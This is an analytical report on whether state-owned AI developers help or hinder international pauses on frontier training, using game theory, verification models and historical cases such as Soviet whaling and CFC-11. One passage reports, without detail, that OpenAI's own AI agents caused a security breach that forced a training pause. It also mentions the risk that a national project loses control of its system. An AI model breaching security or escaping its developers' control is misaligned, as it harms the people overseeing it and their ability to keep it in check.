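# Whether state-owned AI developers make international pause agreements easier or harder

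## What a pause agreement asks of a government, and what state ownership means

A pause agreement is an agreement between states to temporarily stop or cap the training of AI systems above a stated level. People inside the leading AI companies have begun asking governments to prepare for one. Some of these governments own AI developers, hold shares in them or are considering buying shares, and people disagree about whether state ownership would help or hinder a pause.

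One side holds that state ownership would make a pause agreement easier. A government that owns a developer can order it to stop work without passing a new law or facing a lawsuit from shareholders. It can also prove that the work has stopped by opening the developer's buildings and records to foreign inspectors, without needing a private company's permission.

The opposing argument is that ownership gives a government reasons to continue development, because the government itself would lose revenue and prestige in a pause. Ownership also gives rivals a reason to doubt that the government will comply, because a government that can order its developer to halt can also order it to restart in secret, with no independent company to refuse the order or disclose it.

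### What a pause would stop

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Engineers estimate that a training run takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (fragment of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations.

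A good AI chip from 2023 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations take nearly three million chip-days, or 30,000 chips working together for a little over three months. These figures are round and newer chips are faster, but a developer still has to buy the chips, wire them together and find tens of megawatts of electricity to run them. This is why a few companies with very large data centres do this work.

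They also explain why most proposals for a pause rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the number of operations a training run may use. The European Union's AI Act already has a threshold of 10^25 operations, but training above it is legal and only triggers extra duties. A pause would forbid training runs above its threshold. Companies could still sell their existing models and train smaller ones, so most of the income they gave up would be from future models. Data centres would also stay open, which would make inspection harder because a building full of busy chips looks much the same from outside whether the chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one.

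### The four tasks

A pause involves governments because AI companies say they cannot slow down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build the means of slowing down. They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that companies cannot slow down because of rival companies, and that countries face the same problem with each other.

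To take part in a pause, a government must agree to it, stop its own developers, show that they have stopped, and keep them stopped.

A government has to be willing to agree to a pause, and Washington currently is not. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and said he meant to keep it. A government can want to keep such a lead whether the companies that produced it are state-owned or private.

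Stopping is technically simple. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause its model training. The difficulty for a government is getting authority over the people who run the computers, whether through a shareholding, a law or a licence. Formal authority may not be the only influence on developers. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article on the September summit, predicts that Chinese developers would follow their president's line while American developers might not follow theirs. The Chinese models it names come from companies that the state does not own, so if the prediction is right, state ownership is not why those companies would obey.

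Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A government may know that its developer has stopped and still be unable to prove it to a rival. In China, for example, regulators may inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but no independent outsider has a standing right to be present while a model is being trained, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, has proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. If this were adopted, the evaluators would still have to convince a foreign government that they were independent.

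Keeping developers stopped is probably the longest job, because chips improve, governments change, and the advantage of resuming first may grow the longer others hold back. A government therefore needs to make a credible commitment, a promise others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging for the party that made it. The promise can fail in two ways. An unauthorised breach is a violation by a company or agency that its own government did not want, while a deliberate breach is one that the government ordered or knowingly permitted. State ownership should make unauthorised breaches rarer, since an owner can dismiss the managers, but it does not protect against deliberate ones.

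### Degrees of state involvement

"State-owned" is used for a wide range of arrangements. In the strict sense, a state-owned developer is an organisation that trains AI models and is either part of a government or has a government as its controlling shareholder. A minority stake is a government shareholding too small to control the company, whether or not the shares carry votes. State direction is government influence over a private developer through law, licences, contracts, computing supply or party channels, without ownership.

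Owning a developer is different from controlling it. A government can have a lot of say over how a company uses AI in matters of national security, and very little over its commercial business, while owning none of it. Soft nationalisation is the gradual build-up of such powers. It might begin with reporting duties, followed by resident officials, approval for large training runs and seats on the board, with outright purchase as a last resort. The idea started as a forecast about the United States, on the reasoning that buying companies of this size would be legally difficult and expensive, and that Washington could get most of what it wanted without doing so. The forecast may be wrong, for instance if officials become frightened enough of the technology to buy the companies anyway. The distinction between ownership and control holds either way, and for a pause it helps to ask separately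 whether a government can halt training, whether it has inside information about it, and whether it shares in the profits.

| Degree of involvement | Current example | Power to halt training | Inside information | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Yes, by instruction | Yes, if officials ask for it | All |
| Controlling share | Sber, Russia | Yes, through the board | Yes, through the board | In proportion to the holding |
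| Voting minority stake | China's national AI fund in DeepSeek | No, without allies or a veto | Some | Small |
| Non-voting stake | China Mobile and China Telecom in DeepSeek | No | Little | In proportion to the holding |
| State direction | US export controls on Anthropic | Only as far as the law reaches | Only what the law or a contract obtains | None, apart from tax |

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, trains the Falcon family of models. The government has full control of the institute and a claim to any profit, but the institute has given many of its models away, so full ownership need not mean that much revenue is at stake. Sber, Russia's largest bank, trains the GigaChat models. The Russian state owns half of Sber's shares plus one, which is enough to choose the management, while other shareholders receive nearly half the dividends. These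 are the clearest cases of state ownership, but neither organisation's models are among the most capable in the world, so a pause would affect other developers first.

The three things are most visibly separate in minority stakes, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, has minority investors both with and without votes. In its first outside fundraising, in June 2026, investors had to put their money into a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages, and they got no votes. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* names one exception, China's state-backed AI investment fund, which bought in directly and kept its voting rights. The fund contributed about 980 million yuan to a round of some 51 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. That is roughly 2 per cent of the money raised and a much smaller part of the company, so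 the fund has too few votes to stop a training run.

The second funding round, which appeared in company records in November, brought in two state-owned telephone companies. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists China Mobile and China Telecom among the backers of the investment vehicle, and 郑 reports that these investors, like most of the earlier ones, have no votes. China Mobile's investment arm holds 7.65 per cent of a vehicle that holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, so it indirectly owns about 1.3 per cent of the developer. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that state investors together put up more than a fifth of the money, and that DeepSeek gave investors only limited information and almost no room to negotiate terms. Through companies it owns, the Chinese state therefore has a claim on DeepSeek's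 future profits, but that holding gives it no power to halt DeepSeek's work and little information about it, so any power Beijing has over DeepSeek must come mostly from other sources.

Some proposals deliberately make public stakes passive. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for a separate public fund with its votes capped or suspended, so that citizens share in the gains and ministers cannot interfere with the models. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5 per cent stake, which would also go into a fund that pays the public (Ziady 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). There are good reasons for such designs, but a passive stake is close to the worst kind for a pause, because it gives the public a financial interest in continued training without giving the government any means of stopping it. Kalash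 sees a related danger in any public stake, that a state which owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it. A golden share, by contrast, is a special share with a veto over named decisions. If those decisions included new training runs, the government could block them while having almost no financial interest in the company.

A government can direct an AI developer forcefully without owning any of it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities too similar to those of the Anthropic models, as Nolan reports. Both measures restricted who could use finished models. A pause would also need to stop companies from training new models on their own premises, and neither measure shows that the same law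 could do that. The Chinese inspection powers have a similar limit. They apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, so a developer that trained a model and kept it in-house might fall outside them.

Even the profit column is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market and a third of American wealth now depend on expectations about AI. A halt would reduce tax receipts and hurt voters' pensions even if the government owned no shares. The opposing claim therefore has to be that ownership makes the loss worse, or harder to bear politically.

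### The evidence available

No AI pause agreement exists. No state has adopted the draft treaty to halt training, and the United States and China have reached only some much smaller understandings. Their September summit produced a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, but the channel was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the understanding would not change the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve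 humans, Bessent says*.

The evidence about ownership and pauses is therefore indirect. This report uses four historical cases, chosen because an international agreement limited something that states owned and because each has a comparison, so the effect of ownership does not have to be guessed from a single case. Four cases chosen this way can show how ownership helped or hurt, but they cannot establish a success rate.

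The first case is whaling, where Soviet state fleets hunted in the same Antarctic waters as private companies from other countries, under the same 1946 convention. The ships worked far from any witness, whereas data centres have fixed locations, and no government feared that a rival's whale oil would decide a war. The tobacco treaty of 2003 binds both governments that own cigarette makers and governments that only tax them, which makes it the best case for studying the role of revenue. However, it commits states to reducing smoking without requiring anyone to stop production, and a country that sells fewer cigarettes does not fall behind its neighbours militarily.

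The nuclear history includes that rivalry, but because states owned the programmes throughout, it allows a comparison of agreements rather than forms of ownership. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing from 1958 to 1961 without inspectors, while Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other in 1991. Seismic instruments in other countries can detect a large nuclear test but not a training run. Bombs also had no paying customers. For inspection, the closest parallels to AI are the treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993), because a factory that makes vaccines or pesticides can also make weapons, much as one data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors visit both state and private plants, while the biological treaty has no inspectors. Both treaties ban the weapons but leave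 the factories' ordinary business alone, whereas a pause on frontier training would halt work that the companies regard as their main business.

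## How ownership changes the bargain: the arguments and a worked example

A government will join a pause agreement only if it is willing to halt its own developers and believes that its rivals will halt theirs. State ownership may help with one of these conditions and hurt the other. If the US government bought the country's AI developers, for example, it might accept a pause more readily, but China might trust its promise to pause less.

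### Why ownership might make agreement easier

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes an international negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. The leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and, at the other, with the legislators, agencies, companies and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home. Putnam calls the set of deals that could win enough of that domestic support a country's win-set. Governments can agree only on a deal that lies in every party's win-set, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

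Private ownership of AI developers probably makes the win-set smaller. Shareholders would bear much of the cost of a pause, and Putnam expects people with concentrated interests like this to have special influence over whether a deal goes through. A government that owned the developers would not have to defeat them in the legislature or in court. Putnam argues that leaders who are more independent of domestic groups generally have larger win-sets.

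An owner can also ask the developer how many chips it has and which training runs it has planned. The answers make the owner less likely to promise something it cannot deliver and more likely to notice if a manager disobeys.

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks a promise because it prefers to, from involuntary defection, where it cannot get the promise approved at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price customs rule, but Congress refused. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, other leaders worried much more about whether Jimmy Carter could deliver what he promised on energy than about whether he would cheat. A government that doubts its partner's ability to deliver will ask for larger concessions in return for the risk.

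Another argument for ownership concerns the number of parties. Two governments in an AI race deal with each other year after year, so each can reward restraint and punish cheating. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a payoff table that shows why repetition might matter in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round of this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

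Now suppose that the rounds continue indefinitely and that any cheating ends cooperation for good. A party that cheats gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). It therefore gains nothing overall if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. With many private companies, though, every company has to be that patient. If each party has a 90 per cent chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 81 per cent with two parties but only 35 per cent with ten. Punishment also gets harder, since ending cooperation to punish one company hurts the other nine.

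I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because governments would be the parties to a pause agreement either way. The United States and China would still be two parties even if each had five private developers. Ownership might change how many separately managed organisations each government has to make comply.

### The illegal production of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how that can go wrong. It required countries to phase out production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, by 2010. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that emissions from eastern China had risen instead. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded spikes of the gas as polluted air passed over them. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced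 to China* puts the rise at about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, or 40 to 60 per cent of the estimated global increase. Using computer models of the wind, the researchers traced most of it to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

It is less certain who produced the gas. The atmospheric study could not identify the industry. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. Emissions then fell, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates them at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019,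 back at their pre-2013 level.

This looks like an unauthorised breach, since Beijing closed plants once it found them. But air measurements cannot show who owned the plants, whether local officials knew about them, or whether the closures caused the fall. The episode is therefore good evidence that a powerful government can lose track of scattered producers, but it does little to show that private producers are worse than state-owned ones. Frontier AI developers are fewer and more conspicuous than these plants. But the gas drifted to stations in other countries, whereas a forbidden training run would release nothing that a neighbour could sample.

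### Why ownership might make agreement harder

If a state buys its AI developers, their lobby may just move into the government. Putnam criticises scholars who treat the state as a single actor, and he counts agencies and armed forces among the groups whose consent a leader may need. During the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. A state-owned AI developer would probably have a ministry that funded it, boasted about it and defended it in cabinet, where private lobbyists do not sit.

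The government would also have its own revenue and prestige to protect. As the developer's owner, it would have a conflict of interest when it interpreted the compute threshold, ran the domestic inspections and reported the results abroad. Kalash's worry that a part-owner will be reluctant to investigate its own company applies even more strongly to a full owner.

A large win-set makes agreement more likely but weakens a government's bargaining position. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators, which gave him a good reason to refuse further concessions. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot make such claims convincingly. A government that could simply order its developers to stop would have a similar problem, and it might have to accept a lower compute threshold or more intrusive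 inspection than a government with a hostile legislature.

State ownership also raises a commitment problem, because a government that can halt a training run can also restart it in secret. A private company guards against this only if it is free to refuse the government's orders, so private ownership offers less protection in countries where the state closely directs companies.

An old answer to such problems is for a state to tie its own hands, an idea that *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares tying hands with sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer at home if they break their word, for instance by making a promise so public that voters would punish them for dropping it. They sink costs when they pay in advance for a measure such as mobilising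 troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

Fearon was writing about grand strategy and crises, but the distinction carries over to a pause fairly well. A quiet order to a state-owned company neither ties the government's hands nor sinks a cost. A pause law that independent courts enforce would do the first, and dismantling chips would do the second. Governments could do both with or without ownership, though a law ties their hands less if the courts will not enforce it against the government. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested these two signals and two others in experiments and found that all four could improve credibility when the costs were high.

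Lost income makes an owner less willing to pause, but a rival that saw the owner giving up billions would have some reason to believe that the pause was real. The rival may not see the loss, however, because most of it would be income from models that nobody had built, and the owner would publish the accounts itself.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspection could in principle solve the commitment problem, because a state that can see everything its rival does has no need to trust it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom use inspection this way. In their model, one state could arm, and another tries to prevent this by offering a reward that the first state loses if the other state catches it arming. Inspection has to be good enough that the expected loss from cheating outweighs the expected gain. If inspectors learned only whether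 the state was complying, some level of inspection would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

Real inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base's weak points are. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting side would do better by using this information to attack, or to build up its own arms, than by keeping the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely give enough access to deter cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspections have to catch 60 per cent of violations to deter them. A deal could then cover a site where the state can safely allow enough access to catch 80 per cent, but not one where it can safely allow only enough to catch 50 per cent.

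Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count.

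They also compare a country where the press is free and civilian firms own the relevant sites with one where the government is secretive and the military owns them. Inspection is riskier for the second country because it may reveal more secrets. This is the best theoretical reason to expect state ownership to make verification harder, but the comparison changes the press, the military's role and the ownership together. In the model, the risk depends on whether the site holds other secrets. A private data centre that also serves an army may hold many more of these than a state-owned institute that trains civilian models.

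Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control works best when the military version of a technology is easy to distinguish from the civilian one and is not widely integrated into the rest of society. AI in general meets neither condition well. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would be easier to distinguish, and they suggest keeping its training computers away from those that run military AI. A state owner could order that separation, but could just as easily house the computers together to save money.

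### A single national project

Some people want to merge the leading Western developers into one project. This differs from state ownership, since a state could own several separate developers or a private company could buy its rivals, but the two often go together. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Hadshar and Davidson, considers how a merger would affect the race with China. Pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and a country that is further ahead can slow down later with less risk of being overtaken. But China might merge its own developers in response, and bureaucracy might slow a single American project, which could also lose the innovation that comes from competition.

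Hadshar and Davidson argue that if Washington created the project to reach AGI before China, it might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead, because it would have justified the project by the need to win. They also point out that a single project leaves fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. They lean against centralisation, mostly because of the power it would concentrate, but consider the question very uncertain. Their argument about pausing depends on the government's motive, so it would not apply in the same way to a government that bought developers to restrain them.

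Rivals may be unable to tell these motives apart. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, other nuclear powers would see a national project as a threat to their survival and might sabotage or attack it before it was finished. They add that the project might lose control of its system, and that whoever controlled the system could overpower the country's democratic institutions. A government that nationalised its developers to prepare for a pause might therefore provoke the sabotage or attack it was trying to avoid.

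But the same argument also gives a reason for optimism. If racing is this dangerous even for the winner, states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to race only if it expects the other to. In the illustrative payoffs, read as the argument requires, mutual restraint gives each side 10 and mutual racing gives each 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the side left behind gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint has an expected payoff of 10p, and racing has one of 2p + 1(1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. An owner in this situation would have little desire to restart in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, and they present the prisoner's dilemma only as how supporters of racing see the situation.

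I would not rely much on the 11 per cent figure, because the payoffs are illustrative and the argument assumes that AI would give a decisive military advantage and that leaders understand the danger. If governments expect AI to bring large but gradual gains, or think they can control it, the prisoner's dilemma may describe their situation better.

### Willingness: whose losses count

The claim that an owner resists a pause because it loses money needs a comparison, since somebody loses the money under private ownership too. Suppose that a pause would reduce the developers' value by D, and that the state owns a share s. The public loses sD and private owners lose (1 − s)D. Let λ be the political weight of a dollar of private loss compared with a dollar of public loss. Then

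resistance = sD + λ(1 − s)D = [λ + (1 − λ)s]D.

When the state buys another dollar's worth of the developers, the weight of the loss on that dollar changes from λ to 1. Ownership therefore increases resistance if λ is below 1, reduces it if λ is above 1, and makes no difference if λ is exactly 1. The table shows this for a loss of $100 billion.

| Weight of private losses (λ) | No state ownership | State owns half | State owns everything |
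|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 billion | $75 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 1.5 | $150 billion | $125 billion | $100 billion |

The argument that ownership makes governments less willing to pause depends on λ being below 1. λ could be below 1 where the shareholders are foreign or unpopular, or where ministers worry more about their budget than about the stock market. It probably isn't where the owners finance election campaigns and millions of voters hold the shares in their pensions. A small stake makes little difference either way. With λ at 0.5, buying 5 per cent of the developers would raise resistance only from $50 billion to $52.5 billion.

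The formula leaves out taxes, prestige, jobs and the benefits of a pause. A state that taxes the developers at a rate t already bears part of the loss without owning anything, so the effect of ownership is multiplied by (1 − t), but the turning point stays at λ = 1. Prestige could change the answer if halting a national champion would do a government extra political damage, P. Ownership could then increase resistance even where λ is above 1, as long as P is greater than s(λ − 1)D. Jobs would be at risk under any owner, though workers may find it easier to blame a minister who is also their employer. A government that is frightened enough of what a pause would prevent will sign despite a lot of resistance.

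### Belief: a worked example

State ownership plausibly makes unauthorised breaches rarer but may make deliberate ones more likely, and a rival has to weigh these effects against each other. The inputs in this example are invented and describe one country during the life of one agreement. I assume breaches are independent.

| | Five private developers | One state-owned developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unauthorised breach, per developer | 4% | 1% |
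| Chance of detecting an unauthorised breach | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a deliberate breach by the state | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of detecting a deliberate breach | 40% | 40% |
| **Result: risk of any breach** | **22.5%** | **15.9%** |
| **Result: risk of an undetected breach** | **6.8%** | **9.5%** |

Unauthorised breaches by private developers are relatively easy to detect because the government helps look for them. A state owner may prefer to hide a breach by its own developer, which is why the chance of detection in that case is only 40 per cent.

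The risk of at least one breach is 1 minus the product of each party's chance of complying. For the private developers this is 1 − 0.96⁵ × 0.95, or about 0.225. Under state ownership it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.159.

The chance of an undetected breach is the chance of a breach multiplied by the chance that inspectors miss it. This is 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent for each private developer and 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 per cent for the state. The chance of at least one undetected breach is therefore 1 − 0.992⁵ × 0.97, or about 0.068. Under ownership, the corresponding chances are 0.6 per cent and 9 per cent, and the combined chance is 1 − 0.994 × 0.91, or about 0.095. In this example, ownership makes a breach less likely but an undetected breach more likely.

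Fairly small changes to the inputs reverse one result or the other. The most important input is the chance that an owner cheats deliberately, which the example sets at 15 per cent. If it is below about 10 per cent, state ownership reduces both risks, and if it is above about 22 per cent, state ownership increases both. The risk of an undetected breach would also be lower under state ownership if inspectors caught more than about 57 per cent of breaches at the state-owned developer, or fewer than about 65 per cent at the private ones.

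The number of developers matters as much. The risk of any breach is about 16 per cent with three private developers instead of five, almost the same as under ownership. It is about 12 per cent with two and 8.8 per cent with one. So the advantage of ownership in the table comes largely from comparing one developer with five, and merging all five companies without a state purchase would reduce the risk more on these inputs. The figures also assume that the companies decide independently. If the same pressures led all five to cheat together or not at all, they would count as one company, and the risk would again be 8.8 per cent.

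A rival that detects a breach also has to decide how to respond. With these inputs, about eight in nine detected breaches in the private case would be unauthorised, so a government that blamed a rogue company would usually be telling the truth. Under state ownership, about fifteen in sixteen would be deliberate. Putnam warns that a government may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one, and having a private developer to blame makes that excuse more believable. But it also makes an honest government easier to forgive, so an agreement among countries with private developers might survive more unauthorised breaches.

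Whether this would change a rival's decision depends on how confident the rival must be that the other country will hold back. If any breach counts as the whole country racing, the rival would have 77.5 per cent confidence in a country with private developers and 84 per cent in one with a state-owned developer. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs it needs only 11 per cent, so it would hold back in both cases. But if mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 9, racing together 5 and being left behind 0, it needs 83 per cent and would hold back only if the developer were state-owned. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence would be enough. The agreement would have to depend on catching and punishing cheats over many rounds. Undetected breaches would then matter most, and in this example they are more likely under state ownership.

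## Soviet whaling: state fleets that broke a treaty their government had signed

The Soviet state owned its whaling ships, and in 1946 it signed a treaty that limited what they could catch. The fleets broke those limits for about thirty years, and surviving documents show that the ministry in charge knew. The state's power to give its fleets orders was therefore not enough to secure compliance.

### The whaling convention and the Soviet fleets

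Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946 to conserve whale stocks so that the industry could continue. The member governments met every year in the International Whaling Commission, which set closed seasons, closed areas and minimum lengths, and banned the killing of calves and nursing females. Right whales and bowheads, already scarce from earlier whaling, were fully protected from commercial whaling, as were southern humpbacks from 1963.

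The commission also limited the total Antarctic catch, measured in blue whale units. A unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, so whalers could fill the limit with whichever species they found. The limit was 15,000 units in the mid-1950s and 4,500 a decade later. The convention did not allow national quotas, so the main whaling countries divided the catch in a separate agreement, which gave the Soviet Union 20 per cent.

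Each government enforced the rules on its own ships. It had to put an inspector on every factory ship and report its own violations, but the convention had no procedure for reporting another country's. A government could object to a decision within 90 days and then legally ignore it. The Soviet Union objected to many decisions and secretly violated many others.

A Soviet fleet consisted of a factory ship, which hauled whales aboard and cut them up, and as many as 25 smaller catcher boats. The first Antarctic fleet sailed in 1946 with a German factory ship received as war reparations. Five more fleets followed between 1959 and 1963, and the two largest each had more than a thousand people. The Ministry of Fisheries ran the fleets, and the State Planning Committee set their production targets.

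### The hidden catch

Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, or about one in three. The total is inexact because it includes about 5,600 sperm whales that researchers estimated for years with no true records, as the figures in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* show. The unreported number is a net figure, because the fleets also invented catches of some legal species to account for the oil and meat from illegal ones. The Antarctic record shows both unreported and invented catches.

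| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The deception became public in November 1993, when Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, described it to a conference of marine mammal biologists. Researchers could then reconstruct the catch figures because the fleets had kept accurate records for their own use. For each whale, the crew and scientists filled in a "whale passport" recording its species, sex, length and position. The rules required the research institutes to destroy these forms after a few months. Dmitriy Tormosov, a biologist who also worked as an inspector, secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering 15 years of one fleet's whaling.

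*Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, adds interviews with former whalers and scientists, and formerly secret reports by the fleets. These reports do not always agree. In 1968, the Vladivostok fleet's inspectors and scientists recorded 133 protected bowheads, while its production report listed none and included extra fin and sei whales instead. An official in Moscow who read only the production report would have had the wrong numbers, even though the state owned the fleet.

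### How the plan rewarded violations

Whalers who met their production target earned a bonus of 25 per cent of their salary, and those who beat it by a fifth earned 60 per cent. Planners often based the next year's target on what a fleet had just achieved. The Sovetskaya Rossiya fleet, for example, had a target of 128,500 tons for the 1961–62 season and produced about 142,000. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it beat that too. The ministry measured output by the weight of whales caught, as it did with fish, so a carcass that rotted before anyone could process it still counted.

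As whales became scarcer, crews could meet these targets only by breaking the rules. In 1966, the Dalniy Vostok fleet killed 73 per cent of its whales illegally and still missed its target. The fleet's inspectors reported that legal catches alone would not have been enough.

These inspectors were supposed to enforce the convention, but the ministry that ran the fleets also appointed and paid them, and they received production bonuses like the whalers. In 1967 the Dalniy Vostok inspectors described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations. A 1968 report lists 869 illegally caught whales but only 91 fines, which cost 21 people an average of 73 roubles each. The average salary in one fleet a few years earlier was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses.

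Some inspectors tried to enforce the rules. In 1968 those on the Dalniy Vostok stopped the hunting of undersized sperm whales, found few legal ones and repeatedly asked Moscow what to do. Sergey Studenetskiy, a senior fisheries official, told them by telegram to work with the captains and take every measure needed to meet the target. Later, the inspectors received two telegrams at the same time, one in which the first vice-minister of fisheries called the illegal catches unacceptable and another in which two officials suggested adding 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors strictly warned the crews, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. By October it was again killing undersized whales and nursing females in large numbers.

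The three days without a catch suggest that the fleet could follow the rules when its superiors insisted. The bowhead hunt of the same year also ended when the ministry ordered the captain to stop, though the ministry took two weeks to answer the inspector's complaint. Most of the illegal whaling was therefore deliberate, and the ministry knew about it and usually encouraged it. Some officials objected, which fits Putnam's warning against treating a state as a single actor, but those responsible for production usually won. For part of this period, Alexander Ishkov drove the fleets' expansion as fisheries minister and also negotiated the international limits on them as Soviet commissioner.

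### Keeping the catch secret

During the season, the inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling removed protected and undersized whales from the records or recorded them as legal catches. The ministry probably coordinated the false figures from all the fleets so that their combined reported catch stayed within the Soviet quota. It classified the true records, along with doctoral theses that used them, and officers told crews what to say if foreigners asked about the catch.

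In his memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, Berzin, a biologist who sailed with the fleets, recalls that scientists' warnings about the whale populations went into sealed reports that probably nobody read. He condemned the whaling in these reports, but he also worked for the regional office that kept such information out of print. Thousands of people could see what the fleets were doing, yet no insider gave a full public account until the Soviet Union had collapsed. A large workforce therefore offers little protection against secret cheating if the state can punish anyone who talks.

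Foreign whalers and scientists were suspicious of the Soviet fleets. In the early 1960s the commission asked three scientists to assess the Antarctic stocks, and they left out most of the Soviet figures because they found them so odd. One of the three, Sidney Holt, remembered a Soviet fleet captain advising him not to waste too much time on the data. At meetings in Norway in 1960, critics noted that Soviet delegates kept voting for strict limits, and concluded that the delegates thought the rules would restrict only their competitors. But nobody formally accused the Soviet Union at the commission, partly for fear that it would leave.

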